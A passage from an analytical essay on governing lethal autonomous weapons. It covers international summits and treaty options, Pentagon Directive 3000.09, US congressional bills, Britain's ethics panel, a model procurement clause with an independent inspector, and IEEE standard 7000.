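The last route avoids treaties. In 2023, the Netherlands and South Korea began a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). Companies, researchers and campaigners attend alongside ministers, but only governments endorse the final documents. About 60 governments, including the United States and China, did so at The Hague that year. A similar number, without China, endorsed a more detailed "blueprint for action" in Seoul in 2024. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 governments present endorsed the declaration, and both the United States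 and China declined.

The first summit also created a global commission of experts from different regions and professions, which gave people outside government their largest role in the process. In its September 2025 report, *Responsible by Design*, the commission recommended that states and companies deal with responsibility from the earliest stages of a system's design, but it cannot require them to. REAIM has been open to almost everyone partly because it requires so little of them, yet support still fell.

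### Stronger rules or more members

Wider participation has tended to produce stricter treaties that the main military powers do not join. The United States, Russia, China and India belong to neither the landmine treaty nor the cluster munitions treaty. Russia and Ukraine have fired cluster munitions since 2022, and the United States supplied some of Ukraine's.

Members can also leave a treaty when they feel threatened. By early 2026 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, all of which border Russia, had withdrawn from the landmine treaty. This is a worse sign for autonomous weapons than for mines, because most large armies could manage without anti-personnel mines, but many now regard autonomous drones as the future of warfare. Benjamin Tallis of Helsing, a European defence company that uses AI in its weapons, told the 2025 forum that democracies are in an AI arms race that they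 must not lose.

Several governments therefore want to keep the talks in a forum that includes the major powers. Japan has argued for rules that all the relevant states accept, including those with the most advanced technology. South Korea and South Africa both warned in September against splitting the work between forums, although South Africa wants a negotiating mandate and South Korea did not ask for one. Their fear is reasonable, because if only cautious states accept limits, the limits may mainly restrain armies that have less need of them.

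Minor replies that a treaty would reduce the danger to civilians even if some states stayed out. The history of landmines gives this some support. The United States never joined the mine ban treaty, but it hardly used anti-personnel mines after 1991, and most producers stopped exporting them. Drones need chips, cameras and software from many countries, so a treaty that bound the suppliers could also make the weapons harder for others to build. But small computers are much easier to smuggle than mines, as the Nvidia board in the Zaporizhzhia drone suggests.

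The case for staying only in the CCW also depends on the major powers eventually accepting a worthwhile agreement. They did so in 1995, when the CCW banned blinding lasers before any army had used them in war. The ICRC and Human Rights Watch had campaigned for the ban, and the Pentagon dropped its opposition shortly before the conference. But blinding lasers were a minor weapon that few generals would mind giving up. Peixi Xu, a professor in Beijing, told the 2025 forum that China would accept binding prohibitions on autonomous weapons if Britain, the United States and Russia agreed to a total ban. Russia is unlikely to agree soon, since it would not accept even the word "negotiate".

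States can pursue more than one route at once. Two sets of rules on landmines have coexisted since the 1990s. About 160 countries belong to the treaty that bans anti-personnel mines, while the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan have accepted the CCW's weaker protocol, which lets them use such mines if they follow rules on marking, recording and clearing them. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could likewise negotiate among themselves a ban on weapons that target people, with survivors and medical workers taking part, and keep pressing in Geneva for limits on area, time and targets that Russia and the United States might accept.

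## Binding the parties through national law, contracts and standards

A country can bind its own ministry and manufacturers without waiting for the CCW's expert group to finish its text. The Brazilian researchers Ximenes, Salcedo and Ramalho argue in *Towards broadening the perspective on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems' ethics and regulations* that the debate relies too heavily on formal law. They borrow a scheme from the American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, who holds that four forces regulate behaviour: law, social norms, markets and architecture (the design of the things people use).

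An airport can use fines, signs or disapproval from other passengers to stop people sleeping on its benches, but Ximenes and colleagues think fixed armrests are more likely to work. They want similar limits built into weapons. For example, an anti-tank mine can have a sensor that ignores anything as light as a person, and a drone can stay locked until its software is, say, 80 per cent certain of the target.

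A lock like this works even if a soldier would rather ignore it, but someone still has to choose the 80 per cent threshold. By the formula given earlier, that figure treats one wrongful killing as no worse than four missed attackers. Whoever maintains the software can also change the figure, so the other three forces have to determine who may set it and who may change it.

Social norms led Google's employees to protest against Project Maven, and they are also why engineers follow voluntary standards. As for markets, Ximenes and colleagues expect insurers to press for more accurate weapons, because someone must compensate the victims of mistakes. But that pressure depends on victims being able to claim compensation. American courts dismissed the suits over the Iranian airliner, so an insurer of an American weapons maker has little to fear from foreign civilians. The ministry has more market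 power, since it can refuse to buy a drone that keeps no record of its attacks.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. It requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The American government has explained that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible and that judgment need not mean manual control. An officer who decides where, when and why to launch a weapon may satisfy the rule without approving each strike.

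Other requirements are more definite. Testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and test it again if its behaviour changes, for instance through machine learning. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request instructions.

Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and three must approve it again before the forces receive it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions, joined by the under secretary for research in the first and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. The deputy secretary of defense, who like the others belongs to the department seeking the weapon, can waive the review if the military need is urgent.

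The directive exempts supervised defensive guns such as the Phalanx from the senior review. It also exempts most semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. An army could argue that the anti-tank drone is semi-autonomous when an officer sends it after a particular column of tanks, but hardly when it searches a whole valley for any tank it can find. Whether the officials review the drone could therefore depend on how the department itself classifies it.

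Congress requires the secretary to report on how these rules are changed and applied, but the reporting duties give it no power to block the decisions reported. The defence act for 2024 gives the secretary 30 days to tell the defence committees about any change to the directive and explain it. The act for 2025 added a yearly report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and the act for 2026 requires notice of every waiver.

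In June 2026 President Trump ordered another revision of the directive, one that would respect the chain of command and fit the administration's AI policy. His *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* gave the defense secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to make the update, and required a review every year after that. The requirements described above are from the 2023 version.

### The bills in Congress

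The dispute with Anthropic prompted several bills, and Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) compares the ones in the Senate. Nearly all require some form of human control, but they differ more over who may make exceptions.

Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act would bar autonomous weapons from using lethal force without appropriate human judgment. It would also bar the military from letting AI launch nuclear weapons and from using AI for certain kinds of domestic surveillance. The defense secretary could waive the rule on autonomous weapons in "extraordinary circumstances", but only for a weapon that makes no more errors than trained human operators. This limit on errors comes close to writing Ronald Arkin's condition into law, although Arkin hoped machines would do better than soldiers.

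Critics disagree about how strict the bill is. One told Responsible Statecraft that leaving "appropriate" undefined was a loophole that would probably make the law meaningless, while another considered the exceptions very strict. Both could be right, because narrow exceptions make little difference if the rule itself permits almost anything.

Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed would let the secretary exempt a continuously supervised weapon that is "safer and more reliable" than the alternatives, provided Congress is told and does not object. Senator Adam Schiff's bill addresses Robert Sparrow's worry about who is to blame by requiring a named commander to answer for each attack or type of attack. It would also require tests with a realistic number of civilians present.

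Don Beyer, Tom Barrett and Sara Jacobs introduced a bipartisan bill in the House in July. According to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026), it would exempt missile defence but require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for any other intentionally lethal use. Any one of these would suffice, so merely watching a screen might count as oversight. A second provision, which is harder to evade, would for five years require commanders to check every target that AI proposed against a source that did not use AI.

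The annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes, is the most likely way for any of this to become law. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a version based largely on the Coons–Reed bill. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that this version would require ways to supervise and stop a weapon, records of how it selected targets, and a register of failures and near misses. It would also write the directive's review process into law, so a defence secretary could no longer abolish it by rewriting the directive. Just Security notes that the committee adopted Slotkin's prohibitions without the waiver.

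The same text urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies. It also relies on a testing office whose budget the Pentagon had proposed to cut by two-thirds, and the duty to test will have little effect if the office lacks the staff to do it. The House passed a looser version on 22 July, which mainly instructs the Pentagon to update its own directive. On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the text agreed by negotiators from both chambers. Negotiators can soften or drop provisions, so the June version indicates what senators wanted but may not match the agreed text. The bill binds no one until both chambers pass it and the president signs it.

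Outsiders have tried to influence the bill, but only through informal appeals, which legislators could ignore without giving a reason. Faith leaders asked Congress in April for meaningful human control. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026) asked both armed services committees to give service members final authority over lethal autonomous weapons.

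Just Security found that none of the Senate bills systematically requires the military to assess the likely harm to civilians before it uses a system. The bills also don't specify how much time a human check needs. A Pentagon official told a court that AI-assisted software had helped to direct munitions at 2,000 targets in Iran within 96 hours, or about one target every three minutes. Four officers on duty at all times could have spent more than ten minutes on each target, so the pace alone does not prove that the checks were cursory. However, the bills would also allow a single officer to do all the checks.

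### Britain's ethics panel

Britain has given outsiders a formal but weak role. The defence ministry set up an AI Ethics Advisory Panel and listed its members in a policy paper of June 2022. They came from the armed forces, universities, industry and civil society, and included Richard Moyes of the campaign group Article 36. A senior civil servant from the ministry chaired the panel, which could advise on policy but could not make decisions.

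The House of Lords committee that reported in 2023 wanted the panel to look at how the ministry applied its principles in armed conflict, including to autonomous weapons. It also asked the ministry to publish the panel's terms of reference, agendas and minutes. Without them, outsiders could not tell whether the ministry had ever taken Moyes's advice.

The same ministry has a much stronger research ethics committee, which includes lay members and can refuse to approve experiments on human volunteers for the ministry. Unlike those volunteers, civilians near a target do not consent to the risk, so the case for an outside refusal is stronger for weapons. A war is harder to postpone than an experiment, which is a reason to hold the review in peacetime, when the ministry orders the weapon.

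### Putting a moral limit into a contract

In *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute*, Castro (2026) points out that contractors in fields such as aerospace routinely set operating limits on what they sell. A contract can turn a moral limit into a duty that buyer and seller owe each other, and it can be far more specific than a statute. Castro nonetheless wants the main limits set in law, because people will treat a limit as negotiable if one side can remove it by applying pressure.

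Normally only the parties to a contract can enforce it, so an outsider such as the farmer on the tractor cannot. Since 1999, English law has let outsiders enforce a contract that expressly gives them that right. In the United States, a supplier that proves the government broke a contract can usually win money, but not a court order telling the government to stop. The government can also end almost any contract for its own convenience.

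Courts are especially reluctant to hold a government to its promises in wartime. During the First World War, British officials promised the Swedish owners of the Amphitrite that the ship could leave port if it brought approved cargo, then refused to let it go. In 1921 an English judge held that a government can bind itself by an ordinary commercial contract, but cannot use a contract to limit its freedom of action in matters that concern the welfare of the state. A ministry's lawyers would surely cite that case if a supplier tried to ground the ministry's drones.

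Secrecy can prevent a court from deciding a dispute. In 1991 the US Navy cancelled the A-12, a stealth aircraft that was late and over budget. The manufacturers argued that the government had caused the delay by withholding what it knew about stealth. In 2011 the Supreme Court held that no court could test this defence without exposing state secrets, and left both sides where they had been when the lawsuit began. A dispute over a drone's confidence threshold could easily end the same way.

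A term that permits "any lawful use" weakens a contract more directly, because it gives the supplier nothing to enforce on points that the law leaves open, such as the confidence threshold. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* explains that the June memorandum tells agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with its policies. It is unclear whether enforcing a moral clause would count as such conduct, but American suppliers would also have to consider that risk.

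A clause for the anti-tank drone could avoid some of these weaknesses by giving enforcement to an independent inspector:

> 1. The Ministry shall use the Drone only against the targets, and in the areas and weather, listed in Schedule A. It shall publish the Schedule, except for figures that the Inspector agrees to keep secret.
> 2. Neither party shall change the Drone's software or settings without the Inspector's written approval.
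> 3. The Drone shall record every attack, and the Ministry shall give the Inspector the record within seven days. A missing record is a breach.
> 4. After a breach, the Ministry shall stop using the Drone until the Inspector certifies a remedy. The Manufacturer shall have no means of switching the Drone off.
> 5. Only Parliament's defence committee may amend Schedule A. In an emergency the Minister may lift one limit for seven days, once, and shall tell the committee the same day.
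> 6. The Inspector may enforce this clause in court, even after the contract ends.

Suppose that Schedule A forbids attacks in falling snow because the manufacturer had few winter images for training. Such a limit is realistic. Just Security reports that in early tests, Maven's software correctly identified tanks 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and that the software's accuracy was only 30 per cent in snowfall. Now suppose that enemy tanks advance on a town in a snowstorm. The commander launches the drones anyway, and one of them destroys a tractor and kills the farmer.

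If the contract allowed any lawful use, the manufacturer could object only that the launch broke the law of war, and the commander could reply that nothing safer was feasible. Under the model clause, the launch is a breach even if every drone hits a tank, and the inspector can ground the remaining drones.

But the record may arrive a week later, when the battle is over. The commander may also have been right, if the drones were the town's only defence against the tanks. In that case, the fifth paragraph would have let the minister lift the snow limit that evening and tell the committee. A ministry might be tempted to do this before every offensive, so the clause lets it act alone only once and then requires a vote.

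The farmer's family gets nothing from the clause as drafted. A seventh paragraph could promise compensation for every wrongful strike, payable through a humanitarian organisation if necessary. The ministry would then have a financial reason to want better winter images. The clause would still need a statute to support it, because after the Amphitrite case a court might refuse to order a ministry at war to stop using its drones.

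### Turning values into requirements by a standard method

IEEE, an international association of engineers that also writes technical standards, published standard 7000 in 2021. It gives design teams a method for dealing with ethical concerns while they develop a system:

1. The team describes what the system will do, where people will use it and whom it could affect, including people who never touch it.
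2. With stakeholders, the team considers the system's likely benefits and harms, its effect on people's character, and the duties it might breach. From the answers they draw up a list of values and rank them.
3. The team translates each important value into "ethical value requirements", and these into features that engineers can build or rules that an organisation can follow.
4. Designers look for ways in which the system might fail those requirements, and change the design to reduce the risk.
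5. Throughout, the team keeps records and tells stakeholders how it has dealt with their concerns.

In the second step, a surgeon might raise care for the wounded as a concern about the drone. The team could turn this into a requirement not to strike medical facilities, and then into a stored map of hospitals that the ministry must update daily. If somebody later deleted the map to save memory, an inspector could trace the map back to the surgeon's concern and ask who had agreed to drop it.

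The standard doesn't determine which values should take priority. A team could follow every step and still rank the mission above everything else. The team also chooses its own stakeholders. Companies adopt the standard voluntarily, and it gives outsiders no power to stop a project.

IEEE has also worked directly on weapons. In 2024 its research group on autonomy and AI in defence systems published a framework covering the human decisions made throughout the life of such a system. This is close to the problem of the commander who inherits other people's choices. But the framework is a research report, so manufacturers cannot be certified against it.

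IEEE standards are written by volunteers, mostly engineers, academics, consultants and company employees. Working groups are generally open to anyone interested, but the work is unpaid and takes years. Standard 7000 took about five. Approval then requires at least 75 per cent of a larger balloting group to vote, and 75 per cent of the votes, excluding abstentions, to be in favour. A surgeon from a war zone could join in principle, but a field hospital can't pay its staff to attend, as a defence company can. A government that wanted people like the surgeon on a committee would have to pay for their time.

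Ximenes and colleagues propose two simpler tools that outsiders could read. One is a certificate for companies, based on audited answers to 48 questions. The other is a leaflet, like those in medicine packets, that states a system's purpose, test results and side effects. The drone's leaflet would have to warn that the drone recognises few tanks in snow. An enemy who read this warning would wait for snow, so the full leaflet should go only to the inspector, the commanders and allied buyers, with a shorter one for the public.

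### Which instruments work together

| Instrument | Who takes part | How binding it is | How fast it can change | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Elected legislators, whom others can lobby | Binds ministry and manufacturer | Usually months or years | The text, apart from secret annexes |
| Ministry directive | Officials and officers | Binds the forces until the ministry changes or waives it | Days | Often the text, seldom the waivers |
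| Ethics panel | People the ministry invites | Advice only, unless a law gives it more power | Weeks | Whatever the ministry publishes |
| Contract clause | Ministry and manufacturer | Binds those two, mainly through money | As soon as both agree | Often nothing |
| Engineering standard | Volunteers, many of them paid by companies | Voluntary, unless a law or contract requires it | Years | The method, but seldom a company's results |
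| Limit built into the weapon | Engineers, working from a specification | Works until somebody changes the software | Minutes | Only its effects |

To keep either its ministry or its manufacturer from having sole control, a country would need to combine several of these measures. Parliament would pass a statute that listed the permitted target classes and the red lines, created the inspector and an advocate for foreign civilians, and required the model clause in every contract. The ministry would have to work through standard 7000 or something similar with operators, medical workers and the advocate before it set any threshold. The drone would not arm itself unless its software matched the version the inspector had approved.

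A minister who wanted to add trucks to the target list would then need Parliament's consent, and a manufacturer that wanted a looser threshold would need the inspector's consent. A private deal between the minister and the manufacturer would not unlock the drone. The ministry's technicians could probably bypass the lock eventually, but they would be breaking the law. People who reject the weapon altogether could put their case to Parliament before it voted on the target classes, though they might lose.

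The arrangement would fail if it were too slow, because soldiers would soon find ways round an inspector who took three months over an update. The inspector could give same-day approval to changes that only tighten a limit, and keep a firing range ready to test other changes within days.

Parliament could also repeal the statute at the start of a war. In August 1939 Britain's Parliament took a single day to pass the Emergency Powers (Defence) Act, which let ministers govern much of national life by regulation. A treaty can bind a government for longer. A state that leaves the landmine ban must give six months' notice, and if it is at war when the notice runs out, it remains bound until the war ends.
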